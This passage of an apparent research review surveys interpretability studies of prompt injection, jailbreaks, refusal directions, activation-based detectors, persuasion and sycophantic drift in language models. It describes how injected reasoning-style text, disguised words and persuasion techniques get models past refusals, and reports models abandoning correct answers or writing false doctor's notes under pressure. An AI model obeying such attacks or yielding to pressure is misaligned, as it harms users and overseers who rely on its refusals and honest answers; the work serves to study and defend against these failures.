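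Such a difference could easily exist in a real model. In *Role Confusion: Sounding Like the Cause Is Indistinguishable from Being It* (2026), Mogford repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with one consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction. When he compared the activations of the reasoning-style attacks with those of the rephrased ones, about 95% of the difference lay outside the directions that the role probe reads.

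Percentages near 100% can also understate the tags' effect. On gpt-oss-20b, the drop in userness from 99.7% to 87.6% cuts the odds from about 332:1 to about 7:1. These odds are rough because the percentages are averages over many tokens, but the tool tag clearly had an effect. On gpt-oss-120b, the odds hardly changed, falling from about 7.5:1 to 5.8:1.

Separate evidence suggests that models represent whether a command is an instruction to follow or just material to work on. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) put the same command, with or without quotation marks, into prompts that asked the model either to carry it out or to summarise it. They trained a probe to distinguish these cases on prompts where the quotation marks predicted the answer, then tested it on prompts where the pattern was reversed. The probe still reached AUROCs of 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918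 on Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier using only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508.

These two small models therefore represent more than a command's style. But in every prompt, the trusted user's words made the command's status clear, and no attacker's text contradicted them. The experiment didn't test what happens to this representation when someone writes on a web page that they speak for the user.

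### Does role confusion cause the obedience?

The causal claim is that style changes the model's role perception, which in turn makes the model comply. The main evidence in the chat trials comes from rephrasing the imitation reasoning. When Ye and colleagues had another model rewrite it in ordinary language while keeping its argument, average reasoning-ness fell from 79% to 29% and attack success from 61% to 10%. A partial rewrite on gpt-oss-20b lowered reasoning-ness to 42% and attack success to 26%.

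Style clearly affects compliance, but the same numbers would appear whether it does so through the role score or affects the score and compliance separately. The original wording might, for example, resemble text after which the model usually complies. The steep trend across the 626 trials can't distinguish these explanations. Most reasoning-style versions have high scores and most rephrased versions have low ones, so pooling them produces a trend even if the score can't predict which attacks succeed within either group. Mogford found that the score no longer predicted success once he held style fixed. One of the paper's authors accepted this in a reply, suggesting that scores vary too little within one style to be predictive, and agreed that other explanations are harder to rule out here than in the agent trials.

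The author's defence is stronger for the agent trials. The command stays the same, and the researchers measure Userness before the model responds, so compliance can't affect it. A hidden common cause would have to vary with real role tags, respond to a stated role and make the model comply. The author argues that anything that does all this is role identity or a part of it. But a frame might also make the command stand out from the rest of the page, and real user tags might do the same for the text inside them. Userness and success would then rise together even if the model never mistook the command for the user's.

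A more direct test is *steering*, in which a researcher adds a chosen vector to the model's activations and leaves the text unchanged. Mogford steered gpt-oss-20b along the probe's reasoning direction on 16 harmful questions, but attack success did not track the probe's score. When he used a vector built specifically to raise compliance, success instead fell from 25% to 19%. His setup was evidently too weak to show an effect even if there was one. Replacing the activations of the reasoning-style text with those of the rephrased text cut success from 75% to 25%, but an equally large random change to the activations also cut it.

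Zhang, Lee and Park (2026) got a clear result for userness in *Steering Role Confusion*. They recorded gpt-oss-20b's activations for the same command after a user label and after a tool label, then subtracted the tool average from the user average. Adding the resulting vector to the command's activations raised attack success from almost zero to nearly 80%, with 50 trials at each steering strength. Steering towards the tool role brought success down to almost zero. This is the best evidence that role confusion causes injections to succeed, but the vector includes every difference between the labels' effects on the activations, including any difference in how much the command stands out.

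The effect does not carry over to every model. In *CounterSteer* (2026), Russinovich reports that steering along the user–tool direction changed attack success on gpt-oss-20b but not on Qwen3-30B at a comparable strength. A different vector, computed by comparing injections the model had followed with ones it had resisted, did work on Qwen3-30B. Qwen3-30B was also one of the four models in the tag experiments, where user-like text kept 76% userness inside tool tags. So a probe can show that a model misreads roles even when that misreading does not control which text the model obeys.

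Yu and colleagues found that a readable signal may also have little effect until late in the model's processing. On Qwen-2.5-7B, they took pairs of requests that called for different tools and swapped the part of the activation along their instruction-or-data direction. At layers 8 to 16, the swap never changed which tool the model chose, but at layers 18 to 22 it did in 82% to 98% of cases. Both requests in each pair came from the user, so the swapped part must carry more than the difference between instructions and data. In a separate test that bears more closely on injection, reducing the activation along this direction at layer 24 cut attack success from 46% to 26% on a controlled set of tasks.

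### How far the results extend

The tag results held in four models with 20 to 120 billion weights, so they aren't peculiar to one developer. The link to behaviour is less well supported, because all 1,000 agent trials and all 626 chat trials used gpt-oss-20b. That model may be unusually suitable, since Ye and colleagues note that a linear probe could separate user text from answers in every model they tested, but could less often separate out the reasoning, and that gpt-oss-20b is especially good in this respect.

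Results from other models are mixed. On gpt-oss-20b, Russinovich again found that successful injections had higher userness than failed ones at all twelve layers he examined. On Qwen3-30B, userness did not predict success. Gupta and Tembey adapted role probes as detectors for two newer models. The probes separated successful attacks from benign text better than they did unsuccessful ones.

Training is more likely than size to make larger models behave differently, since developers now train them against known attacks. The reasoning attack worked on closed models in 2025, including 17% to 52% of the time on the GPT-5 family, but Ye and colleagues say leading closed models now mostly resist it. Outsiders can't run role probes on those models, so they can't check whether role perception has improved.

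### Perception or memorisation

Ye and colleagues argue that present defences work mainly by memorising attacks rather than by teaching models to tell roles apart, a distinction they take from *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). A model that perceived roles accurately would ignore a command in tool output however an attacker phrased it, whereas one that had memorised attacks would refuse only commands that resembled those in its training. Ye and colleagues favour the second explanation because the probes suggest that models perceive roles badly, and because persistent human attackers beat models that do almost perfectly on fixed benchmarks.

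The conclusion that current models resist by memory requires that they have no other way to resist, but they could also judge whether a command serves their task. A model summarising a web page could reject a command to upload a file because uploading files does nothing for the summary, without identifying the command's source or recognising a familiar attack. Ye and colleagues are wary of relying on the model's judgement in this way, because it shifts control over what to allow from the people in authority to the model. That is a good reason to want better role perception, but it doesn't show that current models resist by memory.

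The premise about perception is also too weak to support the conclusion. Tool tags do lower userness somewhat, and a model could combine that weak signal with others. The gap between benchmarks and human attackers is real, but partly accurate role perception would also produce it, because a determined attacker would find the cases where it fails. Memorisation probably accounts for some of the resistance, but we can't tell from these findings how much.

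The strongest support for their view is how newer models seem to resist the reasoning attack. According to Ye and colleagues, these models appear to have learned to discount reasoning that does not sound like their own, so they still rely on style. But a model that discounts reasoning-like text may also discount its real reasoning, which would make its written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it will do. Similarly, a model that treats every request to upload a file as suspicious will sometimes refuse its own user.

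### Attempts to build sturdier boundaries

Part of the weakness may be that the tags appear only at the edges of a passage, so a word in the middle of a long web page carries its role only if attention brings that information from the tag. Russinovich describes two designs that mark the tokens themselves. Instructional segment embedding (ISE) builds a token's place in the hierarchy into its initial representation. ASIDE rotates the initial activations of all data tokens into a separate set of directions. An attacker who controls only the text of a web page can't remove these marks, but the model still has to learn to rely on them more than on style.

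Developers can also change a model's training without changing its design. SecAlign fine-tunes a model to prefer responses that follow the user over responses that follow an injected command. Russinovich tested it on gpt-oss-20b. Before the training, 70% of attacks that tried to trigger a tool call of the attacker's choosing succeeded, as did 65% of attacks that tried to alter a detail in a legitimate call. After the training, no attacks succeeded in 91 attempts of one kind and 70 of the other. On AgentDojo, compromises fell from 62 to 9 out of 180, and all nine came from tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow instructions in outside content. The model completed about 90% as many ordinary tasks as before.

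These results are good, but they don't rule out memorisation, because the adaptive attacker Russinovich tried used phrasings within the range covered by SecAlign's training. Fine-tuning for role separation may also teach models to go by a text's position in the prompt instead of its role, according to Ye and colleagues' summary of findings by Wang, Jiang and colleagues.

Russinovich's defence, CounterSteer, subtracts a vector from the activations of every token in tool output, without changing the model's weights. Across five models, it reduced attack success rates from 21–100% to 0–17%. Only the version for gpt-oss-20b includes the user–tool direction. The other four use only vectors that separate injections the model followed from ones it resisted.

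Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to check whether a defence changes how a model represents roles or only teaches it to recognise more attacks. If the representation has improved, user-like text inside tool tags should score low on userness, and the model should resist attacks whose wording is unlike anything in its training.

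## What a jailbreak changes inside a model

Unlike a command hidden in a web page, a jailbreak usually doesn't need to disguise its source, because the request comes from the user. The model fails to refuse the request, and researchers can trace that failure in the model's activations.

### The refusal direction

To find out how chat models represent refusal, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared each model's average activation on 128 harmful instructions with its average on 128 harmless ones:

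**r** = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They recorded the activations at the tokens that follow the user's text and mark the start of the reply. Each combination of layer and token position gives a vector **r**. They chose the *refusal direction* by finding the vector that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts while changing little else.

To score a new prompt, a researcher projects its activation onto the direction. This means dividing **r** by its length and using the result as the weights of a linear probe with no bias. Suppose activations have two numbers, with a mean of (4, 3) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. Then **r** = (3, 4), its length is 5, and the scaled direction is (0.6, 0.8). A new request with activation (3, 2) scores

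(0.6 × 3) + (0.8 × 2) = 3.4.

The harmful mean scores 4.8 and the harmless mean scores −0.2, so the midpoint is 2.3 and the request lies on the harmful side of it. If a jailbreak moved the activation to (1, 0.5), the score would fall to 1.0, which is on the harmless side.

Such a score might correlate with refusal without influencing it, so Arditi and colleagues also tested whether changing the direction changes the model's behavior. In 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction from the activations sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that the poses could be dangerous.

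They also examined a jailbreak that appends a meaningless-looking string, found by automated search, to a harmful request. On the small model Qwen 1.8B Chat, the string lowered the refusal signal to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the signal normally attend to the harmful request, but they attended to the string when it was present. The attack seems to work by drawing these heads' attention away from the text that would trigger refusal, although this analysis covers only one string and one model.

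### Refusal is not a single switch

Later work found that a single direction does not fully describe refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found cones, which are regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They also found separate directions that keep their effect on refusal when the others are altered.

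Models also refuse for different reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. On Gemma 2 9B, erasing the direction for any one category undid at most 14% of refusals in a mixed pool of harmful requests, while erasing a direction built from all 11 undid 81%. But adding any of the directions had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and benign requests. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model worded its refusal.

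Models can also refuse without relying on a direction that controls refusal elsewhere. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) tested small models on requests in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking characters. Erasing the direction computed from ordinary English undid at most 2% of these refusals. However, erasing a direction computed from Arabic undid 51% of refusals of English requests on Llama-3.2-3B, so a direction can still work on inputs unlike those it was computed from. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) studied models that reason in writing before they answer. It took reasoning that steering had made compliant, gave it to the model without the steering, and found that the text itself influenced the answer.

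A low score on one refusal direction therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will comply.

### Is it harmful, and should I refuse?

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Harm and refusal are hard to separate when the model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one. To separate them, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused.

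Zhao and colleagues read the activations at two places: the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the chat template's closing tags. At the end of the request, harmful requests grouped together whether or not the model then refused them. At the end of the prompt, requests grouped by whether the model refused them, so a harmful request it accepted lay closer to the harmless requests it accepted. Refusal seems to form partly in the few template tokens between these places. When they removed those tokens, models refused harmful requests much less often.

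The difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request, gives a *harmfulness direction*. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so to distinguish their effects, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

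That second result alone could mean that the refusal direction did nothing. But when Zhao and colleagues added the direction to a harmful request, the answer changed from "Certainly" to "No". That is the wrong answer if the direction represents harm, but it makes sense if the direction promotes words of refusal. A reader of their post about the work objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may only make refusal words more likely, without representing a decision to decline.

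A jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, so a detector that measures harmfulness could catch attacks that a detector measuring refusal would miss. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, which checks whether a request's activation is closer to the harmful or the harmless group. It identified as harmful 75% of the persuasion attacks that had succeeded against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text. The harmfulness signal also remained after fine-tuning that taught the models to accept harmful requests.

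Latent Guard detects harmful requests, whether or not the model complies. It depends on which harms the researcher used to define the harmful group, because harmfulness directions vary between categories more than refusal directions do. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* likewise finds that subcategories of harm do not converge on one direction, and warns that detectors can score well on familiar data by picking up superficial cues.

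### Which signal an attack suppresses

Some jailbreaks suppress the harmfulness signal as well. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals on three kinds of successful attack against Llama-3.1-8B, and found similar patterns on Qwen-2.5-7B. They also built versions of the two directions for the reply, using activations over the reply's first 32 tokens.

| Attack | Harmfulness in the prompt | Refusal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
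|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | High | Low | High |
| Semantic rewriting | Low | High | High |
| Code obfuscation | Low | Low | Moderate |

A harmfulness detector that reads the prompt should catch the first kind and miss the other two. This seems at odds with Latent Guard's 75% on persuasion, which also rewrites the request, but the attacks and models differed. The second row also fits poorly with Chua and colleagues' summary, in which successful attacks suppress refusal before the reply begins. They found that semantic rewriting activated the refusal direction and the model complied anyway.

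The last column suggests that an attack could also be detected after the model has begun to answer. Chua and colleagues interpret this signal as the model recognising harmful content while writing it. But they obtained the reply's harmfulness direction by comparing harmful replies with benign ones, so the direction may only reflect the subject of the text. They also measured the signal for each kind of attack at the token where it peaked, and that position would not be known in advance when a detector is in use.

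The HARC training method trains a model so that harmful content activates both signals together, in the prompt and in the reply. It cut average attack success across four jailbreaks by a factor of about 4.7 on both models, which is some evidence that the link between the signals matters. However, the training also included examples of explicit refusals, which may account for part of the improvement.

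### A jailbreak traced step by step

Directions summarise a model's state but don't show how the model reached that state. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tried to reconstruct this process for one jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to break the model's computation into *features*, each of which tends to be active for a recognisable concept. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the others and to the next word, and drew the result as an attribution graph.

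When a user asks directly how to make a bomb, features for bombs combine with the word "make" to activate features for bomb-making. These activate features for harmful requests, which lead the model to produce the first word of a refusal. The jailbreak disguises the word "bomb" so that the model has to assemble it from fragments. The model then partly complies before it refuses. Researchers traced this in four stages.

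1. The model writes the name without first representing what it means. Separate features each contribute a fragment to the output, and the fragments never combine into the concept inside the model. There is nothing yet for refusal to respond to.
2. The name is now in the reply, and the features for the weapon are active. But the model fails to connect them with the user's request for instructions, so the features for harmful requests stay weak. The two most relevant reach about 30% and 10% of their level under the direct request.
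3. The reply restates the request in plain words, and the features for making the weapon rise to roughly 80% of that level. The model could refuse here, but the probability that it does so immediately is only about 5%. A few words later, about 30% of continuations still back out. Once the reply has named the first ingredient, grammar and consistency carry the model to the end of the sentence or clause.
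4. At the start of a new sentence, the features for harmful requests combine with features that mark the sentence boundary, and the model refuses to continue.

To test the second stage, the researchers artificially activated a feature for making the weapon as soon as its name appeared. The features for harmful requests then became active, and the model could refuse at once. Activating features for the weapon in general raised the probability of refusal to at most 6%. This supports the explanation that the model had not connected the weapon with the request.

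The fourth stage is less certain. When the researchers switched off the sentence-boundary features but held attention fixed, the model mostly refused even more directly, but it kept complying when they let attention change too. Attention must therefore be important, but attribution graphs don't show why an attention head attends where it does.

A failed version of the same jailbreak also shows why it is risky to generalise from one graph. In this version, the weapon's name was less well disguised, and the model refused. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that the features for making the weapon played no clear part in the refusal, and that much of the activity behind it came from parts of the computation the method could not explain. The model also refused a harmless question about detecting such a weapon when the user disguised the name in the same way. It may have learned in training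 to refuse text that looks like this kind of jailbreak, but the researchers found no direct evidence for that.

Timing matters most for detection. In the successful case, a detector checking for recognised harm at the end of the prompt would have found almost nothing, because the recognition came partway through the harmful sentence.

### A detector trained on jailbreak prompts

Other detectors look for any difference between jailbreak prompts and ordinary ones, without first deciding what the difference means. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, use the activations after each layer and the output of its attention heads. For one layer, they arrange the values in a three-dimensional block *X*, indexed by prompt *i*, token position *j* and place in the activation *k*, and approximate it with 20 patterns:

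*X*<sub>*ijk*</sub> ≈ Σ<sub>*r*=1</sub><sup>20</sup> *a*<sub>*ir*</sub> *b*<sub>*jr*</sub> *c*<sub>*kr*</sub>

The value *a*<sub>*ir*</sub> measures how strongly prompt *i* shows pattern *r*. Each prompt has 20 of these values, which a small classifier uses to label the prompt as a jailbreak or benign.

The classifier separated the two groups well in all eight models tested, including versions of GPT-J, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, often from the early layers onwards. Performance was measured with F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The study did not compare the classifier with any other detector, such as one that reads only the text. The jailbreaks mostly used personas, role-play and explicit instructions to ignore safety rules, and none were optimised by computer.

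The classifier worked even on models in which a jailbreak has little or no refusal to overcome. Three were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or refuse, and one was a version of Llama with its refusals removed. The classifier must therefore be detecting something about the prompts, such as their style or purpose, rather than the breakdown of a refusal. In this report's terms, it detects exposure to a jailbreak attempt, and its labels don't show whether the attempt succeeded.

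Kadali and Papalexakis also used the scores to intervene. They skipped a layer's output when the classifier put the probability of a jailbreak at that layer above 70%. They tried this on the Llama model without refusals, with 100 jailbreaks and 100 benign prompts. Skipping layers stopped 78 of the jailbreaks and left 94 of the benign replies intact, while skipping only attention outputs stopped 61 and left 92 intact. They counted a jailbreak as stopped if the reply was broken or repetitive. They report no results for the same prompts without the intervention, so some of the 78 might have failed anyway. Most of the 22 that got through used personas or role-play, even though such attacks were common in the training data.

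### A detector that follows uncertainty

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, train no classifier at all. They measure how uncertain the model is about the next token as it reads through a prompt. To get a prediction from a middle layer, they use the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to that layer's activation. The uncertainty of the prediction is its entropy,

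*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token, and highest when it spreads the probability evenly.

Their best score on two of three models is *monotonicity*, the share of token-to-token steps in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. If that direction is down and five successive entropies are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2, three of the four steps go down, so the score is 0.75. The direction was down for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B but up for Gemma-7B.

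Nikolenko and colleagues paired three sets of harmful prompts with each of two sets of benign ones, then repeated the test with JailbreakBench's benign prompts, which resemble harmful requests in topic and wording. The table gives the average AUROC for monotonicity at a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model.

| Model | Ordinary benign prompts | Benign prompts that resemble harmful ones |
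|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

Scores below 0.5 in the last column mean the benign prompt usually looked more harmful than the harmful one. One of these benign prompts asked how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together rather than whether it is harmful.

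They mainly compared monotonicity with simpler summaries of entropy. On one pair of datasets, average entropy gave AUROCs of 0.669 on Llama, 0.889 on Qwen and 0.617 on Gemma, compared with 0.971, 0.939 and 0.741 for monotonicity. But their full results include a stronger baseline for Llama. The highest entropy anywhere in the prompt, measured at the first layer, gave an average AUROC of 0.930 across the six main pairs. Activations at that layer mostly reflect the identity of each token, so much of the separation may come from vocabulary or length. For example, a longer prompt has more chances to contain a token with very high entropy.

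The method is also further from detecting jailbreaks than its name suggests. The harmful prompts come from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which are collections of harmful requests, not of attacks designed to get those requests past a refusal. The Llama and Gemma versions were base models, so tests on them could not show what happens when a trained refusal fails. Nikolenko and colleagues present the work as a diagnostic rather than a finished detector. They did not compare it with probes or the refusal direction, or test it on attacks known to have succeeded or failed, and they leave both to future work.

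## Persuasion and drift over long conversations

Persuasion and gradual drift are hard to detect because flattery, insistence and repeated false premises also occur in honest conversation. Suppose a user corrects a model's date for a battle by quoting a reliable history, and the model apologises and changes its answer. In a second conversation, the model gives the right date, but the user keeps objecting until the model apologises and offers another. A useful detector would have to distinguish these conversations even though both end with an apology and a new date, because only in the second did the model give in to pressure.

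### Persuasion techniques borrowed from people

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether classic human persuasion techniques work on GPT-4o mini. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied with objectionable requests 72.0% of the time when the prompt used a technique and 33.3% of the time when it didn't.

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger experiment on three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers asked the models for help making six regulated substances. For each of seven persuasion principles, they wrote prompts that used it and control prompts of similar length and tone that did not. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version, for a total of 126,000.

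| Principle | What the prompt relies on | Control | With the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier request the model has already granted | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A shared identity, such as family | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | What other people do | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | A respected expert | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | Limited time | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour to the model | 24% | 31% |

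Overall compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%, and it rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle. The researchers chose substances for which models sometimes complied and sometimes refused, so these rates don't describe drug requests in general. The controls also differ widely from row to row, and Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the principles. The models sometimes noted in their reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them.

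Meincke and colleagues conclude that language models as a class are susceptible to persuasion. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found a less uniform result with a different technique. Refusing a large request makes people more likely to grant a smaller one, which psychologists call the door-in-the-face effect. Jordan tested for this effect in nine models with 60 pairs of requests. The smaller request asked for a negative opinion about one of a class of real institutions. The larger one asked the model to rank them all, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed.

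After refusing the larger request, Claude Opus 5 granted the smaller one 65.8% of the time, compared with 29.3% when asked directly. Compliance also rose by 14 to 26 percentage points for three other Claude models, but it fell by 15 to 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and hardly changed for the other two models. Jordan also tested requests that the models had refused in public benchmarks. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more compliant with them, and Opus 5 became less compliant.

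A text-only filter could detect the technique, but not whether the technique was helping the user or making the model more cautious.

### Giving up a correct answer

In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) tested 60 models from 13 developers in nine scenes. Each scene had four user messages, which stayed the same whatever the model replied. In one scene, a maths teacher insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and grows contemptuous. In another, a user wants a false doctor's note, and in a third, a student wants encouragement to leave nursing school a semester before finishing for an online shop. Six language models judged whether each model kept to a position that Parikh had fixed in advance.

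Models gave way in 22% of conversations in the first three scenes and 34% in the six added later. Newer and more capable models gave way less often, and the rate had a rank correlation of −0.64 to −0.69 with a general index of capability. Capability and release date are so closely correlated that Parikh could not tell which matters. In the later scenes, Anthropic's models gave way in 7% of conversations, OpenAI's in 38%, Google's in 44% and Meta's in 58%. Much of that gap came from the nursing scene, where every GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 model warned the student twice and then apologised for the warnings, a response many readers would find reasonable.

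Of the models that wrote the doctor's note, 94% did so in their first reply, before any pressure had built up. But repetition may have mattered in the scenes about bad plans, where models mostly gave in at the third or fourth message.

Models also change their answers when nobody presses them. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measured this by planting a verdict in the conversation and following it with a neutral second message from the user. After the first stage of its training, OLMo-3 7B abandoned the verdict with an average probability of 0.46. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, and a false claim from the user changed 15% to 34%.

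Without a neutral control, a result is harder to interpret. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen models correct student solutions to engineering problems, along with a message from the student insisting that the work was wrong. On problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected the correct work in 1.6% to 50.0% of cases. Some models may have rejected it because they tend to doubt students' work in general. The student also claimed that the professor and the answer key disagreed, which would be a reason for doubt if it were true.

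A model that never changes its answer would do perfectly on such a test, and would also ignore every valid correction. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, therefore counted both kinds of change after a bare objection to answers in multiple-choice tests. If *a* is the model's initial accuracy, *k* the share of right answers it abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers it repairs, the objection changes accuracy by

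Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

With replies limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers after an objection and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. Since its initial accuracy was 66%, the formula gives a gain of 5.7 points (0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136). The model yielded to the objection more often when it had room to reason, but its accuracy improved overall.

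Current models differ in how well they resist false claims and how readily they accept corrections. Across 32,270 challenges in *Geometric Parrots* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in to false claims least often but was also the least likely to accept a correction. Grok 4.6 resisted false claims similarly well and accepted corrections much more readily. In *CausalT5k* (2026), the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected all its wrong answers under pressure but also abandoned 75.2% of its right ones.

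### Signs of giving way inside the model

A model's written reasoning doesn't always show that the model is about to give in to persuasion. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) found that the most common failure in strong reasoning models was that the final answer became wrong even though the reasoning stayed correct through every turn.

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for an earlier sign by asking eight open models 568 trivia questions and having the user object to their answers in four ways: saying the answer seemed wrong, citing an expert, expressing distress, or appealing to what other people think. The researchers then used the questions on which a model gave way to one objection but held out against another. They took the activations at the last token before the reply and subtracted the average for holding out from the average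 for giving way, which produced a direction. Comparing within each question keeps this direction from just separating hard questions from easy ones.

The direction predicted which objections would succeed with an AUROC of 0.778 on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.720 on Qwen2.5-14B, 0.710 on Llama-3.1-8B, and between 0.57 and 0.68 on the five smaller models. Removing it from Qwen2.5-7B reduced the share of right answers the model abandoned only from 17.8% to 13.0%, and removing it from Llama-3.1-8B had no detectable effect.

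Part of the signal may come from the wording of the objections. Each question appeared only once with each kind of objection, so comparing responses to the same question also meant comparing different objections, such as one from a distressed user and one citing an expert. Many attention heads in the first layer separated the two groups, although they can't yet represent what the model is about to do. Aamir and Bin Adil then computed directions separately within each kind of objection. These pointed broadly the same way, which suggests that wording isn't the whole explanation.

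The model's confidence in its first answer is a simpler predictor of capitulation. In Lee's experiments, it gave AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.80 before the user had objected. Adding a probe of the activations raised the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.06 in three of four runs. A detector of social pressure should have to beat the confidence baseline, because a model that was already unsure is easier to sway.

### Persona vectors

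A *persona vector* is a direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy. Researchers at Anthropic introduced a method for finding these vectors in 2025. In the first step, a language model turns a description of the trait into pairs of contrasting prompts. One pair in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes a character who drops every opinion as soon as he senses disagreement, and another who changes his mind when persuaded but never because someone seems annoyed.

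The model under study then answers the same questions under both prompts. A judge model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, and the researchers discard answers that don't match the prompt that produced them. The persona vector **v** is the mean activation over the tokens of answers that show the trait, minus the mean for answers that show its opposite. The refusal direction is also a difference between two means.

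The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists monitoring among the uses of these vectors. An observer can forecast a reply by projecting the activation at the last token of the prompt onto **v** before the model starts writing. If the conversation has already moved the model towards the state it is in when it flatters people, the projection will be high and the reply is more likely to be flattering.

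This forecast depends on how well the vector captures the trait. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), the first vectors for sycophancy and toxicity worked poorly, partly because the model refused to act out the traits and partly because the judge misclassified answers. More samples and a stronger judge solved both problems. The contrast used to build the vector also comes from prompts that explicitly tell the model to act out the trait, whereas a persistent user moves it in small steps. A vector that separates the two extremes could still miss each small step.

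### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model is from its usual character instead of looking for one trait. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as a consultant or a ghost, and then as themselves. The *assistant axis* is the average activation for the model's normal answers minus the average for its answers in roles it fully adopted.

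To follow a conversation, they average the activations over each reply and project the average onto the axis to get a score. A falling score means the model is moving away from its usual character. Three other language models played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four topics. Scores fell only slightly during help with coding and writing. They fell much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, on all three models tested and regardless of which model played the user.

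This drift may not build up gradually. The content of the user's latest message predicted much of the variation in the score for the next reply (*R*² = 0.53 to 0.77), and Lu and colleagues conclude that it matters more than the model's previous score. Scores were low after messages that disclosed emotional distress or pushed the model to reflect on its own workings, and high after technical questions. But the latest message also depends on earlier turns, so this result can't rule out that they have an effect.

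To test whether drift leads to harm, the researchers had a model play one of the 275 roles in its first reply and then asked it a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model gave a harmful answer. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so distance along the axis accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. The rest depends partly on the character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

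Lu and colleagues also limited the drift with *activation capping*, which stops the score from falling below a floor τ. With **h** as the activation and **v** as the axis scaled to length 1, they replace **h** at each chosen layer with

**h** − **v** · min(⟨**h**, **v**⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨**h**, **v**⟩ is the projection. If the floor is 2 and the projection is 0.5, the formula adds 1.5**v** and brings the projection up to 2. If the projection is already 3, nothing changes.

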